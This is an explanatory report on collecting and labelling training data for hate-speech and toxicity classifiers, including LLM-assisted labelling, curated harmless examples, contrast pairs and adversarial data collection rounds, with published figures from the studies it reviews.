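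A second reader can remove many of these errors. If a second reader with the same error rates checks the 704 negatives, and the two readers' mistakes are unrelated, about 3 hateful posts remain, or 0.5%. If the second reader misses half of the 29 hateful posts, the share is 2.2%. If neither reader knows the coded phrase, the second reading removes none of them.

Wrong labels in a test set also distort measurement. Suppose 2% of the test posts labelled harmless are really hateful, and the classifier flags 80% of those. If it also flags 2% of the posts that really are harmless, its measured false positive rate will be about 3.6% instead of 2%.

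### One question or two: a study of German TikTok comments

Hakimi and colleagues tested how the wording of the review question and the choice of reviewer affect a classifier. They collected comments on the TikTok videos of six German parties to detect hostility towards immigrants, as distinct from criticism of immigration policy. From 277,902 comments, a language model selected 25,974 that discussed immigration.

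In a first pilot, ten crowd workers with written guidelines answered one broad question, whether a comment was anti-immigrant. Agreement was low (Fleiss' kappa of 0.175) because the workers differed on when policy criticism became hostility. The researchers then replaced the question with two narrower ones, whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as anti-immigrant only if both answers were yes.

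With the two questions, alpha was 0.49 on 200 comments that six people labelled and 0.43 on 950 comments that three people labelled. Some of the improvement may have come from the change in reviewers, because the team recruited new people for this version and dropped two of the eight reviewers, one for failing attention checks and one for very low agreement with the others. Most of the remaining disagreement was about the second question.

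An expert relabelled 120 comments without seeing the crowd workers' majority labels and agreed with those labels on 88% of the comments. Agreement was 96% where the crowd workers had been unanimous and 72% where they had split, so a unanimous vote was a useful sign that a label was reliable.

The researchers also gave both versions of the task to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. They drew 5,000 comments, deliberately including many that GPT-5.2 had labelled anti-immigrant, and had people label all of them. People confirmed only 49% of GPT-5.2's positive labels under the broad prompt and 61% under the two-question prompt. Training a classifier on the broad labels would teach it that about 1,000 comments were hateful when people had judged them harmless.

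GPT-5.2 also made the opposite error, calling anti-immigrant comments harmless. The published rates imply that, of the comments it called harmless under the two-question prompt, people judged about 8% to be anti-immigrant. That is twice the share in the worked example above, although some of those disagreements will be human mistakes.

### Human and model labels as training data

Despite these errors, classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels often performed better than those trained on human labels. Hakimi and colleagues trained four pretrained language models as classifiers and tested them against the majority labels. The table shows macro F1, averaged over ten training runs. The GPT-5.2 labels come from the two-question prompt.

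| Training labels | Cost | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base | german-bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from people | $316 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 | 0.740 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 | 0.736 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.718 |
| About 24,700 from Qwen3.5 | $73 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 | 0.739 |

The larger set of GPT-5.2 labels gave the best result with three of the four models, while human labels did best with german-bert. Labels from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, performed about as well as the human labels. Qwen3.5's cost is estimated from cloud computing prices, and the GPT-5.2 costs exclude about $6 for the initial filtering. The wording of the prompt mattered most when there were few labels. With 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels, the two-question prompt beat the broad one by 0.02 to 0.05 in macro F1, but with the full set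 the two were nearly equal.

Each of the 3,800 human training labels came from one crowd worker, and the workers differed a great deal in how often they called a comment anti-immigrant. In the main round, one did so for 37% of comments, while three others did so for 16% or 17%. This was therefore not a test of careful human review. A second reader and an expert might have produced better labels, but at a higher price.

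Active learning made little difference to macro F1. The researchers began with 30 labelled comments and added 50 per round for ten rounds, using four selection rules. Averaged over the rounds, every rule scored within 0.04 of random selection. With human labels, uncertainty sampling averaged 0.658 and random selection 0.647. The 530 human labels would cost $44, more than it cost to label the whole pool with GPT-5.2.

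Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's two-question labels made about two false positives for every false negative, as did those trained on human labels. With Qwen3.5's labels, the ratio was about three to one. However, classifiers trained on either model's labels were more confident when they were wrong. Depending on the classifier, 2% to 14% of errors had a confidence above 90% with human labels, compared with 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% with Qwen3.5's. Uncertainty sampling skips these high-confidence errors, so reviewing the highest-scoring posts matters more when a loop starts from model labels.

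No version of the prompt worked for comments on border control. People judged about a third of 51 such comments to be anti-immigrant, while GPT-5.2 gave that label to about 82% of them with the two-question prompt. Many of the wrongly flagged comments criticised politicians or the decision to open the border in 2015, and one only said that the border had been protected before. Classifiers trained on model labels had the same problem. Border control made up about 1% of the test set but four to five times that share of their false positives. The test set had only about 11 such comments, so removing them barely changed macro F1. A team that looked only at the overall score could therefore miss this kind of error, but reviewing about 50 well-chosen comments would reveal it.

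Hakimi and colleagues caution that the pool was filtered in advance, so active learning might do better on unfiltered posts, and that they studied only one task in one language. They also simulated the active learning loop, revealing labels collected earlier instead of asking people for new ones in each round. The six reviewers saw the comments without the videos. They all lived in Germany, and no one checked their political views.

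### When language models replace reviewers

Other results have been less encouraging. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) asked 17 language models to sort Bangla comments into six categories while answering as a person with a particular identity, such as a woman or a man. Many models changed their labels when the identity changed, which an unbiased annotator should not do. Small changes in the instructions also altered the labels, and larger models were not reliably more consistent than smaller ones. However, all 17 models are older than GPT-5.2, and six categories leave more room for error than a yes-or-no question.

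In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 20 messages in two versions with the same meaning, one in standard American English and one in African American English, and had 19 models label them. Eighteen of the models labelled the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average difference across all 19 was 9 percentage points. All 19 were more likely to describe those versions as angry. Törnberg warns that comparing a model's labels with a small sample of human labels is unlikely to expose this bias. Matched pairs like his are a more direct check.

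Because of this bias, a team collecting hard negatives will too often leave the "hate speech" label on harmless posts in the dialect. A cheap compromise is to use a language model as the second reader and send a post to another person when the model and the first reviewer disagree. This would catch many of the border-control errors, because people and models judged those comments differently. It would miss harmless dialect posts that the first reviewer and the model both mistake for hate speech.

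### Whose judgement counts

Members of a targeted group and outsiders often judge the same post differently. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected six ratings for each of 6,822 texts about eight groups, three from members of the targeted group and three from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the texts. Outsiders more often called a text toxic when members considered it harmless, especially for texts about women, Jewish people, LGBTQ+ people and Black people. For texts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw.

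Outsiders who overestimate harm would confirm wrong flags, and the team would lose some of its most useful hard negatives, while outsiders who overlook harm would let hateful posts into the set of negatives.

Suvarna and colleagues also trained the same language model on different people's labels and tested it against group members' answers on 669 held-out texts. Accuracy was 72.3% with outsiders' labels, 74.9% with a majority vote of members and outsiders, and 75.2% with members' labels. The test favoured members' labels because members also supplied the correct answers. The last two figures differ by only about two texts, so including members among the reviewers seems to matter more than excluding everyone else. A language model wrote the texts, so real posts might give different results.

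Recruiting people by identity may not be enough. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 104 people rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender on a five-point scale of harm. People recruited for direct experience of the topic did not give significantly different harm ratings from the rest. Participants who first had a short conversation with a chatbot about their own experience gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 for those who did not, and agreed with one another less (alpha of 0.07 versus 0.11). They may have inferred from the conversation which answers the researchers wanted. The researchers also wrote the posts so that readers' backgrounds would likely affect their interpretation, so the effect on ordinary posts is probably smaller.

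Knowing the dialect can matter as much as group membership. Sap et al. (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that people were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew it was in African American English. Showing reviewers the dialect is easy, but it can also reinforce their prejudices, according to *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022).

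Such prejudices do affect labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), 641 people rated 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), people with more racist beliefs saw toxicity less often in anti-Black language and more often in African American English. Replacing crowd workers with experts may not solve this, since Rahman and colleagues cite research in which both showed similar biases. Asking speakers of African American English to review posts in that dialect is a more direct remedy.

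Reclaimed slurs are even harder to label, because the right label can depend on who wrote the post. Chance and colleagues asked annotators to judge each tweet twice, first supposing that the author belonged to the group the slur targets and then that the author did not. For tweets with the n-word, the average gap between Perspective's score and the share of annotators who would report the tweet was 0.42 if the author was Black and 0.14 if not, so Perspective in effect scored the tweets as if outsiders had written them. The study had only six to nine annotators per slur, so these figures are rough.

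When a post gives no clue about its author, adding it to the negatives could also teach the classifier to miss abuse from outsiders who use the same words. A team could leave such posts out of training. It could also ask reviewers whether the slur is used to demean someone. Chance and colleagues' annotators agreed most on that question, although their agreement was still low, with an alpha of 0.19 to 0.33.

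### Reviewer welfare

Reviewing flagged posts is more distressing than reading random ones, because far more of them are hateful. Members of a targeted group face added strain when they judge attacks on people like themselves. Several of Munir and colleagues' participants described discrimination they had suffered, and the researchers argue that anyone who asks workers to reflect on such experiences should recognise the emotional labour as a burden on them.

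Research teams commonly warn reviewers about the content in advance and let them stop. Hakimi and colleagues paid £9 an hour regardless of speed and did not penalise anyone who withdrew. Suvarna and colleagues paid at least $16 an hour and provided a guide to mental health resources. Chance and colleagues gave people about two weeks to finish and encouraged breaks. Language models can further reduce reviewers' exposure to hate by labelling the most obvious cases, so people read only the posts that might be negatives and a small sample of the rest.

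## Writing harmless examples by hand

There are three common ways to make curated negatives, the harmless texts that a team adds to fill gaps in its training data:

- **Harmless text with an identity term.** The team writes or finds ordinary sentences, such as "The gay bookshop on Mill Street has moved next to the bakery."
- **Statements from members of the group.** People describe themselves, for example "I'm a deaf cyclist and I finished my first long ride on Sunday."
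- **Contrast pairs.** An editor makes a hateful text harmless with the smallest possible change, such as "shouldn't" to "should" in "Women shouldn't be allowed to referee football".

The first two methods always add harmless examples containing the identity term to the training data. A contrast pair does so only if the editor leaves the term in place, and that choice affects whether the pair reduces or increases false positives.

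### Balancing each identity term

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues tried the first method at Jigsaw, the Alphabet unit that built Perspective. They trained a classifier on 127,820 labelled comments to score Wikipedia discussion comments for toxicity. Toxicity is a broader category than hate speech and covers any rude or disrespectful comment likely to drive someone out of a discussion.

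The researchers listed 51 identity terms by hand and compared how often each appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. The table gives some of the results.

| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments |
|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.1% |

"Gay" was six times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, while "atheist" was not over-represented at all. For the most skewed terms, the team added enough harmless texts to bring the share of toxic comments down to the average for the dataset. If t toxic and h harmless comments contain a term, and the average toxic share is q, the number of texts to add is n, where

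t / (t + h + n) = q, so n = t/q − t − h

With 30 toxic comments and 20 harmless ones, the team would need 250 more harmless texts to bring the toxic share down to the average of 10%. Writing them all by hand would be slow, since each toxic comment needs nine harmless ones. Dixon and colleagues instead took sentences from Wikipedia articles and assumed that they were harmless. Labellers checked 1,000 of these sentences and confirmed that 99.5% were harmless.

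The team did this balancing separately for texts of different lengths. Toxic comments tend to be short, so if all the added texts had been long, the classifier could have learned that "gay" is harmless in long texts and still flagged short ones such as "I am a gay man". The team added 4,620 texts, equal to 3.6% of the original training set. Based on the rounded frequencies in the table, and ignoring length, balancing "gay" alone would take about 3,200 texts, so a few words probably accounted for most of the additions.

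Dixon and colleagues trained the classifier ten times each on the original data, the data with the balanced additions, and the data with 4,620 randomly chosen Wikipedia texts added. They measured how unevenly it treated the terms by adding up the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate, and did the same for false negative rates. They measured overall accuracy with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

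| Measure | Original data | Random texts added | Balanced texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of gaps in false positive rate | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Sum of gaps in false negative rate | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

The balanced texts cut the unevenness in false positives by 29% and left AUC almost unchanged. Random Wikipedia text did not help, so the gain came from the choice of texts rather than the added volume of harmless text. The published sums of the gaps exceed 51, the maximum for 51 terms in a single run, so they presumably cover all ten runs. If so, the average gap in false positive rate fell from about 15 percentage points to 10. The measure shows only how evenly the errors are spread across terms, so a classifier that wrongly flagged every term equally often would get a perfect score of zero.

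### Why templates teach little

Dixon and colleagues measured these gaps on 77,000 artificial texts, which they made by inserting identity terms into templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything". Vasserman's Jigsaw presentation, *Conversation—AI*, compared an early version of Perspective with a later one that had been corrected in this way. The later version was clearly better on template sentences, but its results on real comments were "mixed". The correction reduced bias on short comments, where it had been worst, but did not remove it.

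Templates are even less useful for training than for testing. Combining fifty group names with twenty kind adjectives in the pattern "[group] are [adjective]" produces 1,000 texts in minutes, but those texts contain only 71 different words. The classifier soon learns to score them all near zero, after which training on them hardly changes it. If each text scores 0.02, all 1,000 together correct the classifier about as much as 36 harmless posts that score 0.55.

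The classifier can also get these texts right without changing how it treats the group's name. In the simple odds model, the word "gay" puts a post's odds at 2 to 1, a score of 0.67. If the model learns to divide the odds by 20 when it sees "wonderful", the score for "Gay people are wonderful" drops to 0.09. "My gay neighbour's car won't start" contains no such praise, so its score stays at 0.67.

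Adding hateful sentences with the same pattern does not solve this. The adjective then determines the label, so the classifier learns to look for unpleasant words, which real harmless posts often contain. Becker and colleagues found a wrongly flagged text that begins by calling gay people awesome, then says of being straight, "It sucks, and I'm glad I'm gay." Templates can even create a false association, as HateCheck sentences did with "all immigrants" in OpenAI's classifier.

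More neutral template sentences would probably miss most of the errors that current language models still make. One model that Wang and Song tested wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless HateCheck texts about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. But 8 of those 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. When the researchers compared groups using the same wording, the differences in false positives shrank towards zero. The useful negatives for such a model are reclaimed slurs and quotations of hate, which people have to write individually or collect from real posts.

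### Statements from members of the group

People who belong to a group can write sentences that outsiders would not think of. Google tried to collect such sentences through Project Respect, which it launched at the 2018 Sydney Gay and Lesbian Mardi Gras (Google, *Promoting pride and respect with artificial intelligence*, 2018). Contributors entered up to three identity terms they used for themselves, then wrote positive statements with them. One sample in Google's *Fairness matters* reads "I'm gay and I'm proud to be out". Staff also gathered statements at Pride events in Auckland and San Francisco, and Google promised to release the collection so developers could train their own classifiers on it.

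Neither announcement reports how training on the statements affected a classifier's errors. In *Interpreting Social Respect*, Hutchinson, Pittl and Mitchell (2019) used the statements to examine how two versions of Perspective represented such language internally. For each set of texts, they found a direction in the network's internal activations and checked whether moving a comment in that direction raised its toxicity score. In version 1, this association with toxicity was high for both toxic and neutral comments about LGBTIQ+ people, and moderately high for the Project Respect statements. Version 6 distinguished the toxic comments from the neutral ones and associated the statements with toxicity much less strongly.

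Version 6 had received a correction similar to that of Dixon and colleagues, and nothing in the paper indicates that the statements were in its training data. So the experiment shows that Perspective had improved on this kind of language, but not that Project Respect caused the improvement. In August 2019 the researchers still described releasing the data as a future step. Any later benefit to Perspective will end with the service, and Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives its last day as 31 December 2026.

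The design was also a weak source of negatives because contributors wrote only positive statements. Hutchinson and colleagues note that the language in these statements differs radically from what people write online. A classifier trained on them could learn that "proud" and "happy" are signs of a harmless post, much as it could with templates. Asking contributors to also write a complaint about a landlord or a reply to an insult would give a more useful mix.

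### Contrast pairs for sexism

Contrast pairs are meant to prevent such shortcuts. The two texts in a pair share nearly all their words, so a classifier cannot use the shared words to tell their labels apart. Researchers also call the edited texts counterfactually augmented data.

For *Call me sexist, but* (2020), Samory, Sen and colleagues had crowd workers edit sexist messages so that they were no longer sexist but still made sense. The instructions gave the example of a sentence saying that women are usually less smart than men. A worker could reverse the claim or replace "smart" with "tall". The workers produced about 2,250 edited versions of about 1,300 messages and were paid 20 cents per version. Five people then labelled each version, and the team discarded the 2.3% that a majority still considered sexist. At the usual rate of six cents a label, checking each version cost 30 cents,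 10 cents more than writing it.

The researchers trained classifiers on two versions of each dataset, both with equal numbers of sexist and non-sexist messages. In one version, the edited texts replaced half of the non-sexist messages, so the two versions were the same size. They also built a harder test in which every non-sexist message was an edited one.

A logistic regression model, which adds up a weight for each word, had a macro F1 of about 90% on ordinary tweets when trained on the original data, but below 70% on the harder test. Models trained with the edited negatives did at least as well on the harder test as on the ordinary one. They also did slightly better on ordinary messages than models trained on the original data, though within the margin of error, and caught 1% to 10% more of the sexist messages, depending on the dataset.

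The gain was smaller on statements the team had collected from psychological questionnaires that measure sexist attitudes. BERT models trained on a mix of all the datasets reached a macro F1 of 0.60 on these statements when the training data excluded edited texts and 0.63 when it included them. Much of the large improvement on the harder test may therefore have come from the models learning how these workers edited messages.

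Training with edits also made the model treat some gendered words as stronger signs of sexism. The weight towards sexism rose from 2.94 to 3.28 for "girl" and from 2.05 to 2.80 for "man", and "women" joined the five strongest signs of sexism at 3.19. "People", "kid" and "person" became the three strongest signs of a harmless message. This suggests that many workers had removed the sexism by replacing a gendered word with a neutral one. Samory and colleagues regarded the new weights as an improvement, because the old ones had reflected accidents of the data, such as the name of a television host. But a model with the new weights is more likely to flag a harmless post about women.

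### When contrast pairs add false positives

A calculation shows why the choice of edit matters. Suppose that a model that adds up word weights gives a score of 0.6 to both "Women shouldn't be allowed to referee football" and its harmless version. The original is labeled 1, so training raises the weight of each of its words by 0.4 units. The harmless version is labeled 0, so training lowers the weight of each of its words by 0.6 units.

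If the editor changes "shouldn't" to "should" in "Women shouldn't be allowed to referee football", "women" appears in both texts and the model's weight for it falls by 0.2. If the editor instead writes "Toddlers shouldn't be allowed to referee football", "women" appears only in the sexist text and its weight rises by 0.4. The second pair differs only in "women" and "toddlers", so the model can get both labels right only by treating "women" as more hateful than "toddlers".

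In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested whether this happens in practice. They replaced about half of the original hate speech training data with edited texts from the pairs in Vidgen and colleagues' four-round project, and a quarter of the original sexism training data with Samory and colleagues' edited messages. They then tested the classifiers on tweets containing identity terms and on HateCheck, using only its texts about women for sexism. The table shows the results without and with edited texts.

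| Task and test | Model | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, tweets | BERT | 36% → 43% | 56% → 76% |
| Hate speech, tweets | Logistic regression | 12% → 31% | 7% → 47% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | BERT | 24% → 8% | 65% → 87% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | Logistic regression | 45% → 50% | 53% → 72% |
| Sexism, tweets | BERT | 16% → 37% | 36% → 67% |
| Sexism, tweets | Logistic regression | 19% → 29% | 29% → 44% |
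| Sexism, HateCheck | BERT | 32% → 49% | 43% → 59% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | Logistic regression | 32% → 60% | 35% → 68% |

The false positive rate rose in seven of the eight comparisons, even though macro F1 improved in all eight.

Recall also rose every time, so part of the change may be that the classifiers flagged more of everything, as they would with a lower threshold. The ratio of recall to the false positive rate gives a fairer comparison, because precision at a given prevalence depends on it. For hate speech, the ratio improved in all four cases. For sexism, it fell with BERT on both tests, from 2.3 to 1.8 on tweets, and barely changed with logistic regression. Contrast pairs would therefore have raised precision on posts like these for hate speech but not for sexism.

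The only large improvement was BERT's on HateCheck. For example, it stopped flagging expressions of affection such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". Sen and colleagues suggest that this is because 55% of the hate speech edits changed emotive words. Such edits keep the group's name and train the model to use what the text expresses about the group.

To compare kinds of edit directly, the team sorted the pairs using word lists and trained more models on data in which 20% of the texts were edited. Some models were trained with only edits to identity words, some with only other edits, such as an added negation, and some with an equal mix. BERT had the highest false positive rate when trained with only identity word edits, both on HateCheck for both tasks and on tweets for hate speech. For hate speech on HateCheck, the extra false positives came with no gain in F1, and the equal mix avoided them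 without lowering F1.

The size of the effect depended on the model. On harmless texts with gendered words from the original sexism collection, logistic regression wrongly flagged 35% when trained on edits to identity words and 23% when trained on other edits. BERT wrongly flagged 29% and 27%. BERT's use of context may make it less sensitive to any one word.

However, the group's earlier paper, *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021), found that edits to identity words helped classifiers most on data from new sources. A team whose main problem is false positives should still ask editors to keep the identity term and change what the text says about that identity group. It can allow some edits to the term itself if it also adds plenty of harmless texts containing that term.

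### Negatives written by language models

Language models can write harmless examples much faster than people, but their edits do not always change the label. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared contrast pairs written by people with pairs from the language models ChatGPT, Flan-T5 and Polyjuice, a smaller model built to rewrite sentences. For sexism, the models wrote only harmless versions of sexist messages. For hate speech, they turned hateful texts into harmless ones and harmless texts into hateful ones.

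Sen and colleagues trained classifiers on equal amounts of data and tested them on datasets from other sources. For hate speech, human edits gave the highest macro F1, with ChatGPT's close behind. For sexism, a mix of human and machine edits worked best. Pairs from Flan-T5 and Polyjuice gave poor results, largely because many of the edits were too slight to change the label. Polyjuice, for example, changed "engineering" to "managers" in "I do not like female engineering teachers", which left the hostility intact. The researchers had deliberately skipped human checking and assumed that every edit changed the label, so such texts entered the training data as negatives. They concluded that people need to check the labels of machine-written pairs. Their main results do not include false positive rates, so it is unclear whether machine edits increase false alarms as human edits can.

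Language models have improved a great deal since then, and researchers now use them to write whole datasets. In *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), eight language models wrote short monologues about 34 groups. Each prompt described a speaker and asked for either positive or negative views of one group. Six automated judges then labelled each text, and it counted as hateful if at least four of them labelled it that way. Of the 791,283 texts, 681,495 were labelled not hateful. About half the prompts had asked for negative views, so many of these texts are probably critical or unfriendly without being hate speech. Such remarks are harder to write from a template than praise, and more likely to confuse a classifier.

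They are also the texts that automated judges are most likely to mislabel. On a sample of 400 texts, the judges' label matched the majority view of three people 87% of the time, and 98% of the time when all three people agreed. Most of the mismatches were therefore on texts that people also disagreed about.

The final training set had 33,726 hateful and 33,726 harmless texts, spread almost evenly across the groups. Further training on it raised the average F1 of four existing hate speech classifiers by 0.5 to 4.3 points. All four gained most on HateBench, which also consists of texts written by language models, and the gains on human-written posts were less consistent. One classifier's score rose from 82.7% to 87.1% on HateBench but fell from 90.8% to 84.6% on Davidson and colleagues' dataset of tweets.

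The variety of the texts mattered as well as their number. With 10,000 texts about five groups, using eight language models instead of one raised average F1 by 3.9 points. GPT-4o-mini's texts were also more varied when the prompt described a speaker than when it only asked for negative remarks about a group. Generating the whole collection took about $120 in fees and 40 hours of GPU time, not including labelling.

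Zhang, Yang and colleagues added hateful and harmless texts together and reported mainly F1 and accuracy, so the contribution of the harmless texts is unknown. To help isolate it, researchers could train one classifier on the hateful texts with existing negative examples and another on the full set, then test both for false positives on real posts.

*ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026) also uses synthetic data, but it adds only toxic text to the classifier's training data, not negatives. A language model writes neutral sentences, which serve only as a reference point for a second model that learns to write toxic text unlike them. The method is meant for datasets with too few hateful examples, so its improvements in macro F1 are not evidence that machine-written negatives reduce false positives.

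## Collecting and retraining in rounds: results in English

A classifier makes different errors after retraining, so several teams have collected hand-written examples in rounds, with annotators trying to trick each new version. Researchers call this adversarial data collection. Its effect on precision depends on whether annotators look for wrongly flagged texts as well as missed abuse.

### Collecting only missed abuse

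Dinan, Humeau and colleagues ran an early version at Facebook (*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, 2019). They trained a BERT classifier on about 115,000 Wikipedia comments, a tenth of them offensive. Crowd workers then submitted messages they considered offensive but the classifier marked safe. "Offensive" meant anything unfit for a friendly conversation with a stranger, which is broader than hate speech. The researchers collected 1,000 such messages per round, retrained the classifier and repeated the process twice.

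The classifier became harder to trick. Workers could earn up to five points per session, and their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 1.6 in the third.

However, no one collected harmless messages that the classifier wrongly flagged. The researchers used small talk between strangers as negative examples, with nine lines for every offensive message. The table shows how the classifiers then performed on ordinary Wikipedia comments.

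| Training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments only | 85.3% | 81.5% |
| With round 1 | 78.6% | 84.3% |
| With rounds 1 and 2 | 73.3% | 85.4% |
| With rounds 1 to 3 | 71.4% | 86.1% |
| With 3,000 offensive messages written freely | 82.2% | 82.0% |

These rates imply that wrong flags rose about two and a half times over the three rounds. For the last row, workers wrote offensive messages without a classifier to beat, and the researchers added the same kind of small talk. Precision fell by only three points with these messages, so the larger loss came from the adversarial ones. Only 1% to 3% of the adversarial messages contained profanity, compared with 18% of the freely written ones. The classifier probably learned to treat some ordinary wording as a sign of abuse, and the small talk contained too little similar wording to correct it.

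### Four rounds with hateful and harmless entries

Vidgen and colleagues asked annotators to trick the classifier both into missing hate and into flagging text that wasn't hateful. They first trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 468,928 texts from 11 English datasets; 22% of the texts were hateful or toxic. They hired and trained 20 annotators, paid them £16 an hour and had two experts oversee them. Each classifier is named for the round in which annotators tried to trick it, from M1 in round 1 to M4 in round 4.

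1. In round 1, annotators wrote whatever they thought would trick M1 and saw its verdict immediately. A second annotator checked each entry, and experts reviewed the 1,011 entries that the second annotator marked as incorrect.
2. In round 2, annotators worked from 22 prompts based on known weaknesses of classifiers. Twelve of these were for harmless entries, such as counter-speech, "black" used as a colour, or anger at an institution. Annotators also began making contrast pairs, so half the entries from this round on are edited versions of other entries.
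3. In round 3, they based their entries on real hateful posts, changing each one substantially.
4. In round 4, each annotator concentrated on one group and also looked for difficult harmless texts, such as neutral discussions of that group.

The four rounds produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. The team trained a new classifier after each round.

Annotators often made a hateful text harmless by replacing the targeted group with something like "the local council", reversing the sentiment, negating the attack, or quoting the attack to comment on it. They did this without seeing the classifier's prediction.

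In round 2, some annotators fell back on templates to cover many groups and exploit a weakness repeatedly, and the team then banned them.

People also found the later entries harder to judge. Krippendorff's alpha fell from 0.82 in round 2 to 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4. Some of the classifier's remaining errors are therefore probably on texts that people disagree about.

### Error rates by round

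The table shows how often each classifier was wrong about the entries that annotators wrote for it.

| Round | Classifier | Entries | Share hateful | Harmless entries flagged | Hateful entries missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M1 | 11,157 | 65% | 64.6% | 49.2% |
| 2 | M2 | 9,996 | 50% | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| 3 | M3 | 9,950 | 50% | 20.5% | 35.1% |
| 4 | M4 | 10,152 | 50% | 23.7% | 31.7% |

The paper's text swaps the last two figures for rounds 1 and 4, but its table has them in the right order. For round 1, only the table's order fits the class counts and the overall error rate of 54.7%. The swapped figures would give an overall rate of 59.1%. For round 4, the error rates for the separate types of hate average about 32%, which also matches the table.

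The false positive rate on these entries fell by two thirds between rounds 1 and 3. This is only a rough measure of the classifier's improvement, because the entries changed each round. Annotators became more skilled, which would hide some of the improvement. From round 2 they also wrote half the entries without feedback, which could make the improvement look larger than it was.

Testing all four classifiers on the same texts gives a better comparison. Vidgen and colleagues set aside a tenth of each round's texts for testing and reported macro F1 scores out of 100.

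| Classifier | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 44.84 | 54.42 | 66.07 | 60.91 |
| M2 | 90.17 | 66.05 | 62.89 | 60.87 |
| M3 | 91.37 | 77.14 | 76.97 | 74.83 |
| M4 | 92.01 | 78.02 | 75.89 | 75.97 |

Training on round 1 doubled the score on the round 1 test but did not improve the score on the round 4 test. M2 had mainly learned to classify the kind of entry that annotators wrote in round 1. The large improvement on the later tests came with M3, the first classifier trained on round 2.

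Classifiers can also learn the habits of particular annotators. About half of each test set came from annotators who wrote none of the training data. M3 scored 85.04 on round 2 texts by the same annotators as its training data, but 77.14 on the round 2 test set. Some of that gap may be because the team used the first set to tune the classifier. Still, a team that tests only on texts by its regular annotators is likely to overestimate its progress.

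### Mixing old and new data

The training portion of round 1 had about 8,900 entries, less than 2% of the combined data. Every text normally counts equally in training, so the new entries would have had little influence. The researchers therefore repeated them, since five copies of an entry have about five times the effect of one.

For each round, they tried several numbers of copies, from 1 to at least 100, and kept the number that worked best on the latest texts set aside for tuning. They ended up with 5 copies of round 1, 100 of round 2 and 1 of round 3. The table shows the approximate mix used to train M4.

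| Source | Different texts | Copies of each | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting collection | 468,928 | 1 | 35.5% |
| Round 1 | 8,900 | 5 | 3.4% |
| Round 2 | 8,000 | 100 | 60.5% |
| Round 3 | 8,000 | 1 | 0.6% |

Repeating examples in the training data helped somewhat. M3 scored 74.83 on the round 4 test, compared with 71.59 for a classifier trained on one copy of everything M3 had seen. Other numbers of copies may work about as well, because results typically varied by no more than about 5% across the options. Repetition also multiplies labelling mistakes, so a hateful text that reviewers wrongly accepted as a negative in round 2 would count a hundred times.

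The team also trained a classifier on the 8,000 texts from round 2 alone. It scored 74.88 on the round 4 test, level with M3, which was also trained on the starting collection and round 1. On the round 1 test it scored 80.73, compared with M3's 91.37. The older data therefore added almost nothing on the hardest entries but helped the classifier keep doing well on round 1 entries. All these tests consist of hand-written entries, so they do not show how much the starting collection helps with ordinary posts.

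### The balance of hateful and harmless entries

After round 1, M2 did worse than M1 on the harmless sentences in the HateCheck functional tests. M2 classified only 67% of them correctly, compared with 91% of the hateful sentences. M1 got 60% of the test sentences right overall.

Round 1 was the only new data M2 had learned from, and 65% of its entries were hateful. Adding five copies of each entry raised the hateful share of the whole training set only from 22% to about 26%. The mix changed much more among short, hand-written sentences about social groups, where hateful entries now outnumbered harmless ones almost two to one. M2 may have learned to treat that style of sentence as a sign of hate. Dinan and colleagues' classifier had a similar problem, since its difficult new examples were all offensive.

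From round 2 on, Vidgen and colleagues collected almost equal numbers of hateful and harmless entries. M4 correctly classified 95% of HateCheck's hateful sentences and 93% of its harmless ones. From M2 to M4, the false positive rate fell from 33% to 7% and recall rose slightly. The ratio of recall to false positive rate, which determines precision at a given prevalence, rose from 2.8 to 13.6.

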